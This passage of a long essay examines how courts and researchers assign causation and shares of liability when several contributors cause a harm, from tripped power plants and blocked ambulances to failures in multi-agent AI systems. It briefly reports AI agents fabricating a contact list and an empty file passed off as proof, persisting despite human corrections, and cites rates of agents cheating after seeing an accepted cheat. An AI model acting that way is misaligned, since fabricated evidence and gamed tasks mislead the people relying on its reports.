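| Halpern's 2015 version | Any two plants together | A and B | A and B |

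The verdicts also depend on the grid's limit. If the limit is actually 1,200 MW, losing A and B is not enough to start the cascade, so C becomes a but-for cause. If the plants tripped independently, C is the only but-for cause. Revising the estimated limit by 200 MW can therefore change the owner of plant C from a bystander to the main defendant.

To choose between these models, a lawyer needs engineering evidence, including each relay's setting, the voltage at each plant and a simulation of the grid with one trip removed. A timeline alone is not enough. When two plants trip a second apart, the first trip may have caused the second, or both plants may have responded to a rise in voltage that began elsewhere. In Spain the voltage was already rising when the Granada transformer tripped. Calling that trip a but-for cause of the blackout therefore requires showing that, without it, the rise would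 not have disconnected enough other plants to cause the blackout anyway.

Causation is harder to prove for a learned system than for a relay, because nobody can calculate from a setting what a better-trained system would have done. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that even a well-designed AI agent sometimes makes harmful errors, as does the person it replaces, so a victim struggles to prove that better training would have prevented a particular error. Herbosch suggests that making developers and operators disprove causation would encourage them to keep detailed logs. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would make the log of exchanges between user and agent the main evidence. That would help when one person's agent goes wrong, but when several companies' agents are involved, a court would need all their logs and a model of how the agents affected one another.

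Courts have dealt with a similar problem in cases about disease. According to a draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third*, a summary of American law that many courts follow, courts have generally let a jury find that a substance caused a particular victim's illness if exposure to it more than doubles the rate of the disease. They reason that more than half of the cases among exposed people would not have happened without the exposure.

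The same reasoning could apply to AI agents, and the evidence would be much easier to produce because an expert can rerun the agents with and without the suspected cause. Vaid's rates of cheating, 94 per cent after an accepted cheat and 4 per cent after honest work, imply that about 90 of every 94 cheats that followed an accepted cheat would not have happened without that example. The argument is weaker if the reruns differ from the real event in ways that affect the agents' behaviour, and the conditions of a disaster are hard to reproduce.

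### Merged fires and section 27

Long before the NESS test was named, courts refused to let two wrongdoers escape liability by blaming each other. In the best-known American case, decided in Minnesota in 1920, a railway's fire merged with another and burned the claimant's property. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* explains that the railway's fire was not a but-for cause, because the other fire would have done all the damage without it, but the court still treated it as a cause. Wright and Puppe doubt that anyone could have proved either fire sufficient to cause the damage, but the court required only that the railway's fire be a "material element" in the destruction.

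Under Section 27 of the *Restatement*, if each of several acts would have caused the harm at the same time without the others, each counts as a factual cause. The Tenth Circuit's *June, et al v. Union Carbide Corporation, et al* (2009) repeats the *Restatement*'s example of two campers who carelessly leave their campfires burning. The fires join and destroy a lodge that either fire alone would have destroyed, so each camper's carelessness counts as a cause.

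The three plants do not fit those words, because even C, with 900 MW, could not have brought down the grid alone. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read the rule more broadly by using the *Restatement*'s idea of a causal set. According to the court's summary, quoted in Tort Report's *court uses new restatement to clarify* (2009), a defendant can be liable if its conduct was "a necessary component of a causal set" that would probably have caused the injury without the other causes. All three plants would meet this test, which is very close to NESS. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* reports that courts also impose liability where any two of three factors would have been enough to cause the harm.

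The outcome is less certain in Massachusetts. Kafker's opinion adopted section 27, but its jury instruction concerns a defendant whose act was "fully capable of causing the plaintiff's harm", which was not true of any of the three plants. Kafker adds in a footnote that causal sets are only an aid to thinking and do not change the but-for standard. A judge who took the instruction literally could find none of the three owners liable.

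The merged-fire doctrine is still the best fit for machines that fail independently, provided courts apply it to sets of acts that are sufficient together as well as to single sufficient acts. In a cascade it is often unnecessary, because the but-for test already identifies A and B as causes. Kafker called cases of multiple sufficient causes "exceedingly rare", while Wright and Puppe maintain that they are not. Such cases may well become more common with machines, because units that share a setting tend to disconnect together, even if fewer disconnections would have been enough to collapse the grid.

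One of the competing causes may also be nobody's fault. Suppose lightning disconnects B and C while A's badly set relay trips by itself. A still passes the NESS test, but its owner can argue that the relay left customers no worse off, because they would have lost power anyway. Wright and Puppe accept this as a limit on legal responsibility when nobody is responsible for the other causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, however, that courts almost always hold the wrongdoer liable even if the other sufficient cause was natural.

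### Safeguards that were missing anyway

Many failures in a disaster are omissions by a person or machine. Suppose a voltage surge can be stopped only if the grid operator sends a signal and a plant has equipment that responds to it. The operator sends nothing, and the plant's owner never installed the equipment. Either failure alone would have let the surge through, so neither is a but-for cause.

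The but-for test fails here as it did with the two campfires, but courts are less willing to make an exception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when either of two omissions would have been enough for the harm, courts in the English-speaking world mostly hold neither party liable, even if both had a duty to act. This is a serious gap for interacting systems, because two organisations that each neglect half of a safeguard may be less likely to be held liable than one that neglects all of it.

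This gap in liability could extend even to the three plants. A plant that disconnects harms the grid only by withdrawing support it needed. Philosophers call this double prevention, and their usual example is a person who stops a lifeguard from saving a swimmer. That person is often liable, but usually not if someone else's act would have blocked the rescue anyway. A lawyer for plant A could argue that its disconnection was more like holding back a lifeguard than lighting a fire. A court would have good reason to resist this argument, because accepting it for every plant would leave customers with nobody to sue even though all three plants had been proven at fault.

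### When nobody knows which machine did it

Another group of doctrines applies when nobody can tell which wrongdoer caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice*, decided in California in 1948, two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion at the same time, and a pellet from one of their guns hit him in the eye. The court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his, and neither could. The *Restatement* has a similar rule, which applies if the victim sues everyone whose wrongful conduct created the risk and proves that at least one of them caused the harm.

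Requiring each defendant to prove that it was not a cause would suit a case in which a driverless taxi from one of two companies blocked an ambulance, both companies had been careless and no record showed whose car it was. It would also give both companies a reason to keep records. It would help little with the three plants, because everyone knows which relays tripped and each owner could prove that its plant was not a but-for cause.

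*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a 1980 California case, extended the idea to a whole industry. Women had developed tumours after their mothers took DES, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later few families could identify the brand. The court let the women recover damages from each manufacturer they sued in proportion to its market share, unless the manufacturer could show that it had not made the pills their mothers took. Wright and Puppe note that New York's highest court later denied even that defence to companies that had sold DES for use in pregnancy.

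The nearest parallel in Spain is the small solar installations that tripped where the operators could not see them. If several makers had sold inverters with the same defective setting, market share might be a reasonable substitute for the missing records. The parallel is limited, because thousands of inverters would have acted on the grid together and every maker would have contributed. Each DES victim's injury came from the pills of one company, or at most a few, so most of the possible culprits were innocent of it.

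In the English case *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers negligently exposed them to it. Doctors could not establish which exposure had caused the disease. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held each employer liable because it had materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but within months Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma.

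*Barker* is hard to apply to machines because their risks depend on each other. Each employer's asbestos raised a worker's risk whatever the other employers did. But plant A's trip creates no risk of collapse if B and C stay connected, and makes collapse certain if exactly one of them trips. A court applying *Barker* would have to state A's share of the risk, which changes with what the court assumes about the other plants.

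These doctrines would be more useful for the traffic jams in San Francisco. An ambulance crew can identify the car directly in front of it, but not which of several hundred stalled cars, dark signals and confused drivers made the jam long enough to matter. Kafker's court faced a similar problem with asbestos and other toxic substances. Although it criticised an older test as confusing, it kept that test for those cases. Under the test, a defendant is liable if its conduct was a "substantial" contributing factor. A victim of the jams might ask for the same exception, but would still need evidence that Waymo's cars contributed more than trivially to the ambulance's delay.

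### Does NESS make too many things causes?

Even critics acknowledge the influence of Wright's test. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, called it the most successful work on the subject in recent years. Lawyers who defend companies and doctors are warier. Weigand (2019), who later represented the nurse practitioner in Kafker's case, warns in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* that causal sets may lead courts to find causation where a defendant's conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. Plant A is such a case, since the grid would have collapsed even if A had not tripped, and would have survived if A alone had tripped.

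The worry is greater for smaller contributions. Suppose a grid blacks out if it loses 1,000 MW, and a 1,200 MW plant and a 400 MW plant trip together. The large plant is enough to cause the blackout alone, and the small one is neither necessary nor enough. Wright would still count the small plant as a cause, by describing the large plant's loss as "at least 600 MW", which the small plant brings up to 1,000. Puppe rejects that description and would not count the small plant. On Wright's view, a single rooftop solar panel that tripped in Spain could be a cause of the blackout there. Courts are inconsistent about such minor contributors.

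Defenders of NESS reply that this is harmless, because being a cause is only the first condition for liability. The but-for test is hardly more selective. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, England would probably not have defeated the Spanish Armada without timber from Scotland or oxygen in the air, but nobody lists them in an account of the battle. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, treats causation, legal responsibility and ultimate liability as separate questions. The *Restatement* makes a similar division and places a trivial contribution to a sufficient set outside the scope of liability, which would exclude the solar panel.

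Requiring fault narrows the list much further. The transformer near Granada, the operators who reconnected lines and the owners whose relays met the grid's rules may all have contributed without being at fault. The fault must also have affected the outcome. Suppose the rules required a plant to stay connected up to 440 kV, its owner set the relay to 430 kV, and the voltage passed both levels within a second. The plant's trip helped cause the collapse, but the wrong setting only made the plant trip less than a second earlier. Unless the earlier timing affected the other plants, the owner's breach of the rules did not cause the blackout.

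The harm must also be of the kind whose risk made the conduct wrongful. In an example from the *Restatement*, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a nine-year-old, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the child might have shot someone, so he is not liable for the toe. Similarly, the owner of a badly set relay might be liable for a blackout but not for the injuries of a technician who fell when the breaker's noise startled him. Liability can also be ruled out if the harm was unforeseeable or a later event broke the chain of causation.

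These filters address Weigand's worry about liability better than the worry about proof. A confident expert could easily describe a causal set without showing that it would have been enough to cause the harm. The Tenth Circuit guarded against this when former residents of Uravan, a uranium-milling town in Colorado, blamed radiation from the mill for cancers and thyroid disease. Their experts were prepared to say that the radiation had substantially contributed. The court rejected the injury claims because the residents had no evidence that they would have stayed healthy without the radiation, or that it belonged to a set of causes sufficient to make them ill. The customers of the three plants would need a model of the grid to meet the same requirement.

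## Can each contributor's share be calculated?

Even when all three plants are known to have helped cause a collapse, their owners need a method for dividing the cost. If the collapse cost customers €60 million, the owner of plant C could owe €40 million or nothing, depending on the method and on how the plants failed.

### Three formulas for one collapse

The simplest method divides the loss according to the power that each plant took off the grid:

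share = power the plant lost ÷ power all the plants lost

The plants lost 2,000 MW between them, so A's share is 20 per cent, B's is 35 per cent and C's is 45 per cent. Anyone with the plants' records can check these figures, but they measure how much power each plant lost, not how much it contributed to the blackout. The shares would be the same if C tripped after the grid was already down, and C's owner would then pay €27 million for a blackout its plant did nothing to cause.

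The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, measures influence. The calculation covers every order in which three sound relays could become faulty one at a time. A plant's share is the fraction of those orders in which the grid collapses when that plant's relay becomes faulty. When the plants trip independently, any two can cause the collapse but one alone cannot, so the grid always collapses at the second faulty relay. Each plant comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a share of one third.

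In the cascade, where each trip sets off the next, the grid collapses only if the relays at A and B are both faulty, and C's relay makes no difference. Whichever of A and B comes later in the order therefore brings the grid down. A comes later in three orders and B in the other three, so each gets half and C gets nothing.

The general formula also covers harms that come in degrees. For a contributor *i*:

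share of *i* = the sum, over every group *S* without *i*, of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of contributors, |*S*| is the number in group *S*, and *v* is the harm that results when only that group misbehaves. An exclamation mark after a whole number means multiplying it by every smaller whole number down to 1. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which the members of *S*, and nobody else, come before *i*. For plant A in the independent case, only the groups B alone and C alone matter. Each has a weight of 1! × 1! ÷ 3!, or one sixth, and the two weights add up to one third.

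Shapley shares always add up to the whole harm, a property known as efficiency, as *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) explains. This makes them attractive for dividing a bill. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure without that property:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

In this formula, *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the contributor became decisive. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote was decisive, so each supporter's degree is one sixth.

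When the three plants trip independently, the grid would have depended on A if B had stayed connected. Making A decisive therefore takes one change, which gives A a degree of 1/2. The same is true of B and C, so the total is 1.5. In the cascade, A and B are decisive without any change, so each has a degree of 1 and C has 0.

| Method | Independent trips, 1,000 MW limit | Independent trips, 1,200 MW limit | Cascade, grid down before C trips |
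|---|---|---|---|
| Power lost | A 20%, B 35%, C 45% | A 20%, B 35%, C 45% | A 20%, B 35%, C 45% |
| Shapley value | One third each | A 1/6, B 1/6, C 2/3 | A 1/2, B 1/2, C 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | One half each | A 1/2, B 1/2, C 1 | A 1, B 1, C 0 |

Degrees can also add up to less than one. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's degree of responsibility is zero, and Suzy's is one half because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. The measure shows how close a contributor came to deciding the outcome. It can rank the three plants but cannot divide €60 million between them. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a scheme that combines the two approaches, using the Shapley value to distribute blame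 within causal models like Chockler and Halpern's.

The degree of responsibility fits the way people judge. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews experiments in which participants assigned responsibility to members of a group that had counted triangles. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted their answers better than either a simple but-for model or a model based on how far each member's count was off. People who judge several owners separately may therefore assign more than 100 per cent of the blame in total.

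### Scoring every action before a crash

A Shapley calculation for three plants needs only eight scenarios, one for each combination of sound and faulty relays. But groups of AI agents can take hundreds of actions before something goes wrong. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) tried to score each action's contribution. They simulated an economy and a financial market with ten language-model agents each, and a social network with 20. They counted an event as extreme when a measure of risk, such as the unpredictability of inflation, passed a threshold that experts had set.

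The method treats each action as a separate contributor. To find how much risk a group of actions produces, the researchers rerun the simulation, keep those actions unchanged, and replace all the others with "safe" actions that experts chose. An action's score is its average effect on the final risk across these reruns. The scores of an agent's actions add up to that agent's share.

The simulated economy ran for about 34 steps on average, so its ten agents took about 340 actions. An exact calculation would have to evaluate 2<sup>340</sup> combinations of those actions, which no computer could do. Tang and colleagues used 1,000 random samples instead, which reduced the work to about 340,000 evaluations. To check the estimates, they shrank the economy and the market to four agents and five steps, which left about a million combinations, few enough to calculate exact scores. The estimated and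 exact scores had a similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that the two sets have the same pattern.

That check covers only the arithmetic. To test whether high scores pick out the actions that matter, the researchers replaced the ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones and reran the simulations. With agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the risk fell by 45 per cent in the economy and 60 per cent in the market. Replacing ten random actions cut it by 8 and 1 per cent. When a language model chose the actions to replace by reading the record, the reductions were 14 and 5 per cent. This suggests that rerunning events is a much better way to find the actions that matter than having a model read the record.

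Replacing the highest-scoring actions did not always reduce the risk. With agents running Qwen-Plus, replacing the top three in the economy raised the risk by 32 per cent, although every rival method did worse. A Shapley score averages an action's effect over many combinations of actions, so removing the action may not help in a particular combination. For the same reason, a plant's owner can have a large Shapley share even if the grid would still have collapsed had the plant not tripped.

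Tang and colleagues measured how unequally agents contributed to extreme events using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents contribute equally and approaches 1 when one agent contributes everything. The coefficient averaged 0.43 to 0.61 in the economy and the market, and 0.33 to 0.40 in the social network. Contributions were clearly unequal, but the paper overstates this when it concludes that a small subset of agents typically drives an extreme event. A coefficient of 0.4 could mean that six agents out of ten contributed equally and the other four contributed nothing.

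The timing of the risk is a more useful finding for an investigator. In the economy, most of the risk had built up long before the event, on average between a fifth and just over half of the way through the run, so an investigator who examined only the last few steps would have missed most of what led to the event. In the market and the social network, most of the risk formed just before the event.

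Forcing actions to repeat can hide how a cascade started. In the three-plant example, C would trip even in a rerun where B stayed connected, because C tripped on the day. A and C would then be enough to bring down the grid, as would B and C. Each plant would get a one-third share, and the result would not show that A had set off the others. An analyst who wants the shares to reflect this has to let each relay respond to the changed conditions.

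A formula that divides harm sensibly may still give poor incentives. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) compared methods of assigning blame to agents that cooperate over a series of decisions in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They found that the Shapley value is not "performance-incentivizing", meaning it does not reliably reward an agent for acting better, and that another method, the Banzhaf index, can assign agents too much blame.

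The Banzhaf index measures how often a contributor makes the difference across all possible groups of the others, instead of across all orders. For plant A there are four such groups: neither B nor C, B alone, C alone, and both. When trips are independent, A makes the difference in two of the four, so its index is one half. B and C have the same index, so the owners together would pay €90 million for a €60 million loss.

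### Searching a log for the decisive step

Developers of AI agents usually want to find one mistake to repair rather than divide responsibility among contributors. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this search, called failure attribution, into a standard test for software. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow correctly, would have made the task succeed. This is a but-for test applied to a single step. If several mistakes pass the test, the earliest one counts.

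The Who&When collection contains 184 failures from 127 systems of agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels until they had discussed them. The best automated methods identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. On logs from a hand-designed system, the best method identified the right step in less than 9 per cent of cases.

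Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because one agent may act many times in a log. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. A court might need to know only the agent if each one belonged to a different company, but it would also need to know the step to determine what the company should have done differently.

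Accuracy at identifying the decisive step rose a good deal in 2026. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, had a language model map how each step depended on earlier ones and then estimate what a correction would have changed. With the best of six models, this method found the decisive step in 53.2 per cent of Who&When's short logs, which average about nine steps. On the long logs, which average about 52, the best result was 24.1 per cent. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, trained a small specialised model that beat the strongest methods they compared it with by about 5 percentage points on short logs and 10 on long ones. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports another method that outperformed those it was compared with, but every method in that comparison was still markedly less accurate at identifying the decisive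 step than at identifying the responsible agent.

The highest figures come from another collection, TracerTraj. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a model on labelled failures, and it then identified the right agent in 81.0 per cent of new cases and the right step in 63.3 per cent. A general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did so in 54.3 per cent of cases for the agent and 32.7 per cent for the step. Training on similar failures helps, but few are available for a rare disaster.

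Much of this progress also depends on failures that researchers made on purpose. For the collection Who&When Pro, they took successful runs, planted one error in each, and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). This method has the advantage that the planted error is known to be a but-for cause of the failure. However, planting errors can leave clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the collection, the agent's log contains no reasoning after the faulty step. No diagnosis is needed to find the error there, because picking the last step with any reasoning is correct 99.7 per cent of the time.

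A planted error also guarantees at least one culprit, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these failures have several acceptable answers. Failures that arose without a planted error appear in newer collections, including TraceElephant and CatchBench, which *RecordRoute* (2026) used for testing. Scores on those failures are a better guide to what software could do after an accident.

### When careful experts disagree

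Every score depends on the label being right. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked three experts to review 289 logs independently and mark every step that had helped cause the failure. Only 16.2 per cent of the marked steps were marked by all three experts, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one. The experts disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60 per cent of cases.

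Much of the disagreement is probably real, though careless labelling could produce similar figures. The experts had at least five years' experience and had passed interviews and trial tasks. They each spent about 31 minutes on a typical long log, and for each step they marked, they wrote down the reason and what the agent should have done instead. In the paper's example, two analysts agree on what happened but disagree about what counts as a proper way to do the task. One expects agents to search the web first and blames a step that the other accepts, because the other thinks starting with code is also reasonable.

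In the cascade of three plants, a sound relay at either A or B would have saved the grid. One careful expert might therefore name A for starting the sequence and another might name B for passing it on, and both would be right. Zhang's rule is to name the earliest mistake, which Zhu and colleagues defend as the simplest explanation when errors spread. This is sensible for a developer deciding where to start repairs. But if a court used the rule to divide liability, A's owner would pay everything, even if B's relay was much further outside the required settings.

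A real incident described by Reid and colleagues is just as hard to attribute to a single step. In mid-2025 four AI agents, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, were organising an event together. The o3 agent invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The o3 agent made the first mistake, but an honest reply from Claude Sonnet would probably have ended the confusion, and better handling of the human corrections might have too.

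Other experts have agreed much more closely. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled the critical step in each of 486 failures. Their agreement was 0.91 on one set of tasks and 0.67 on a set of longer programming tasks, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their question was narrower, since they had to identify one critical step, whereas In's experts could mark as many steps as they liked. The right approach to the tasks may also have been clearer. Emergency work often has several defensible approaches, so In's results are probably the better guide to what would happen after a disaster.

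In and colleagues also report that language models give different answers when they analyse the same log repeatedly, and they treat this as further evidence of ambiguity. This is weak evidence, because the models generate text partly at random and their answers would vary somewhat even without ambiguity.

Sometimes no single step is decisive. Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways a search for the responsible agent can fail: the record may be incomplete, it may be complete but hard to interpret, or causation may be diffuse, meaning that the harm comes from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions. Better records help with the first two problems, but when causation is diffuse, only the participating agents together can count as the cause.

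The three plants come close to this when they trip independently, although their settings were not reasonable. Correcting any one relay would not have saved the grid, so there is no decisive error under Zhang's definition. As a fallback, Wang and colleagues name the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. Measured in megawatts, that step is plant C's. This method always names a step, but here it picks C's only because C is the largest plant, and a reader could easily mistake that for a finding that C caused the collapse.

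Designers cannot always prevent shared responsibility by arranging who decides what. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that when parties decide one after another and each contributes meaningfully, more than one of them will be responsible in some cases. Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which roles will be accountable, so that an organisation does not depend on finding a single culprit afterwards.

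### What can change the result

Calculating any counterfactual share means comparing what a machine did with something it might have done instead, and the choice of comparison can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose the voltage at plant A rose so high that even a properly set relay would have tripped. If the analyst compares A with a plant that stays connected, A's Shapley share in the independent case is one third, or €20 million. If the analyst compares A with a plant whose relay meets the rules, A's share is zero, because that relay would also have tripped, and B and C pay €30 million each. A court that wants to charge owners for breaking the rules should use the plant with the compliant relay as its comparison. Tang's experts face the same choice when they decide which action would have been safe.

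The analyst also needs a way to rerun events. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such methods as commonly changing the system, sampling or rerunning it, and comparing the results. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states in its title that the rerun is necessary. Instead of rerunning events, Wang's method has a language model estimate what would have happened. This uses fewer resources, but the result is an informed opinion.

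Even a genuine rerun can mislead, because repeating an early step also repeats everything after it, and a better outcome may be due to later luck. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) measures how a step shifts the whole range of outcomes and includes a rule for this problem. The rerun should also match the conditions of the day. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* uses only background conditions that are consistent with what the investigators observed. For a grid, that would mean the demand and weather at the moment of the collapse.

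Engineers already have good models of power grids, but for the San Francisco blackout they would need one that combined the dark traffic signals, Waymo's software and staff, other drivers and the fire engines. Each party could build its own model, and much of the dispute would then be about which one to believe.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Wang's full method takes about five minutes per log, compared with 15 seconds for the simplest method, but even five minutes is negligible in a lawsuit. The number of combinations in an exact Shapley calculation doubles with each added contributor, but a court could treat organisations, rather than individual actions, as the contributors. Six organisations would need only 64 scenarios. Most of the expense would come from running each scenario through a trustworthy model.

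Someone still has to decide what counts as one contributor, and this leaves room for manipulation. Suppose the plants trip independently and the grid's limit is 1,200 MW, so C's share is two thirds. C's owner then describes the plant as two units of 450 MW, each with its own relay. Losing any three of the four units would bring down the grid and losing two would not, so each unit gets one quarter. The owner's total falls from two thirds (€40 million) to one half (€30 million), although the same 900 MW disconnected. The owners of A and B each pay €5 million more.

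A court could prevent this by treating machines as one contributor if they have the same owner or share the setting that failed. It would have to apply the rule consistently, because an owner can also gain by splitting an opponent's machine into several contributors. In the cascade, A and B each pay half. If A's owner showed that B tripped only because two separate devices were both faulty, there would be three necessary devices, and A's share would fall to one third.

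A causal share also does not measure fault. Plant A's Shapley value is one third whether its owner ignored the grid's rules, followed bad instructions from the relay's maker or set the relay as the regulator required. Chockler and Halpern come a little closer to measuring fault with the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility that a party should have expected from what it knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of one tenth.

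Suppose plant A's owner had reason to think there was a 10 per cent chance that B and C also had faulty relays that would trip with A's, and otherwise expected both plants to hold. A's trip would have a degree of responsibility of one half if the other relays were faulty and zero if they were not, so the owner's degree of blame is 5 per cent. Chockler and Halpern note that in law, what a person should have known may matter more than what the person did know. An owner who never asked about the other relays could not use that ignorance to lower the figure.

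They acknowledge that their measure leaves out the party's intentions and the alternatives it had. Wang and colleagues similarly offer their software as an aid to diagnosis, not as an automated judge of accountability. A court could reasonably use a calculated share to test an expert's claim that one plant "mainly" caused a blackout. Before holding the owner liable, it would also have to decide what a careful owner would have done.

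## When is an operator at fault for failing in an emergency?

Negligence law deals with what a careful plant owner or taxi company would have done. According to the California Legislature's analysis of *AB 316*, a victim in that state must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach actually and "proximately" caused the injury. Proximate cause is the older name for scope of liability, which limits a careless party's liability to the kinds of harm whose risk made its conduct careless.

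A defendant breaches its duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would. Learned Hand, an American judge, proposed a rough test for this in 1947. It treats leaving out a precaution as careless if:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Juries don't do this calculation, but the test shows why emergencies are hard to judge. Precautions look wasteful because a disaster is unlikely in any given week, but a single disaster can harm thousands of people.

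### Excuses that a disaster offers

Courts make allowances for people who have to act fast. California juries are told that someone who faces a sudden danger they did not cause need only act as a reasonably careful person would in that situation, even if another choice later looks safer. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation* (1941), an armed robber got into a New York taxi and the driver jumped out while it was moving. The taxi hit a mother and her children, but the court found that the driver was not negligent.

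This excuse applies less easily to a driverless taxi, because engineers chose its response to a dark signal long before the blackout, with time to think and run tests. The doctrine better suits the people on shift. It clearly fits Dave Montoya, the electrician who helped shut down the rest of the San Francisco substation so that firefighters could enter. It fits Waymo's managers less well, because the blackout was about four hours old when requests from the cars surged. PG&E could not rely on the doctrine at all if its own poor maintenance had started the fire.

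A defendant may also plead an act of God, meaning a natural event so extraordinary that reasonable care could not have prevented the harm. A fire in a switchgear cabinet is not a natural event, even if damp contributed to it. A storm is natural, but the defence is weaker if the storm was forecast or similar storms had happened before. Winter Storm Uri froze Texas power plants in February 2021, but a freeze in 2011 had already caused blackouts there, and federal regulators had recommended better protection against cold.

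Another defence is that someone else's later act was a superseding cause, which ends the defendant's liability. Waymo could hardly argue this about the blackout. If the company was careless, its carelessness lay in preparing badly for widespread signal failures, which is what the blackout caused.

PG&E would do better to argue that Waymo should bear part of the loss than that Waymo's stalled cars broke the causal chain between PG&E's fire and the late ambulance. Dark signals predictably delay ambulances, and the driverless cars only changed how the delay came about. New York's highest court took a similar view in *Koch v. Consolidated Edison* (1984), where it refused to rule out claims for looting damage during the city's 1977 blackout just because the looters had chosen to commit crimes.

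### "The machine decided"

California also bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The bar applies when a victim sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. AB 316 added it to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46, which has been in force since 1 January 2026.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had successfully used the argument that the legislature was closing off. It gives the failed example of Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

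The ban is narrow. An industry group and the state's Chamber of Commerce feared that it would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an automated system. Amendments in September 2025 clarified that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that another person or company was at fault. Victims must still prove every element of their case, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025). A supporter of the bill told the committee that the bill would not make a case easier to prove.

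Waymo therefore can't defend itself by arguing that its cars chose to wait. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the surge in requests, or that PG&E was at fault. A relay with a fixed threshold probably falls outside the law, which covers only machines that "infer" how to produce an output. This exclusion should matter little, since a court is unlikely to accept that a relay acted independently of the person who set it.

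The blackout happened 12 days before AB 316 took effect, so a court might have to decide whether the ban applies to lawsuits about it. The decision would probably make little difference, because the defence was already weak.

The legal writer Srinivasan objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence when several companies' AI agents cause harm together. On a plain reading, every company whose AI allegedly caused the harm loses it. The more serious gap is that each company can still blame the others. If company A's agent gives a task to company B's, and B's gives part of it to company C's, all three companies can admit that their agents acted for them and still deny being careless. Srinivasan adds that a victim without a record of what passed between the agents may be unable to prove which company is right.

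### How much of the chain must someone foresee?

Whether an event was foreseeable often depends on how precisely we describe it. It was easy to predict that a power cut might leave driverless cars blocking emergency crews, even though nobody predicted that a damp insulating board would burn on the Saturday before Christmas and leave hundreds of taxis waiting for remote help.

Courts mostly use the broader description of what had to be foreseeable. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The explosion was a freak event, but the workers' employer was liable because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable. Under *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), California judges decide whether a duty exists by asking whether the general type of conduct is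 likely enough to cause the general type of harm that occurred. The jury can then consider the details of the case when it decides whether the defendant was careless.

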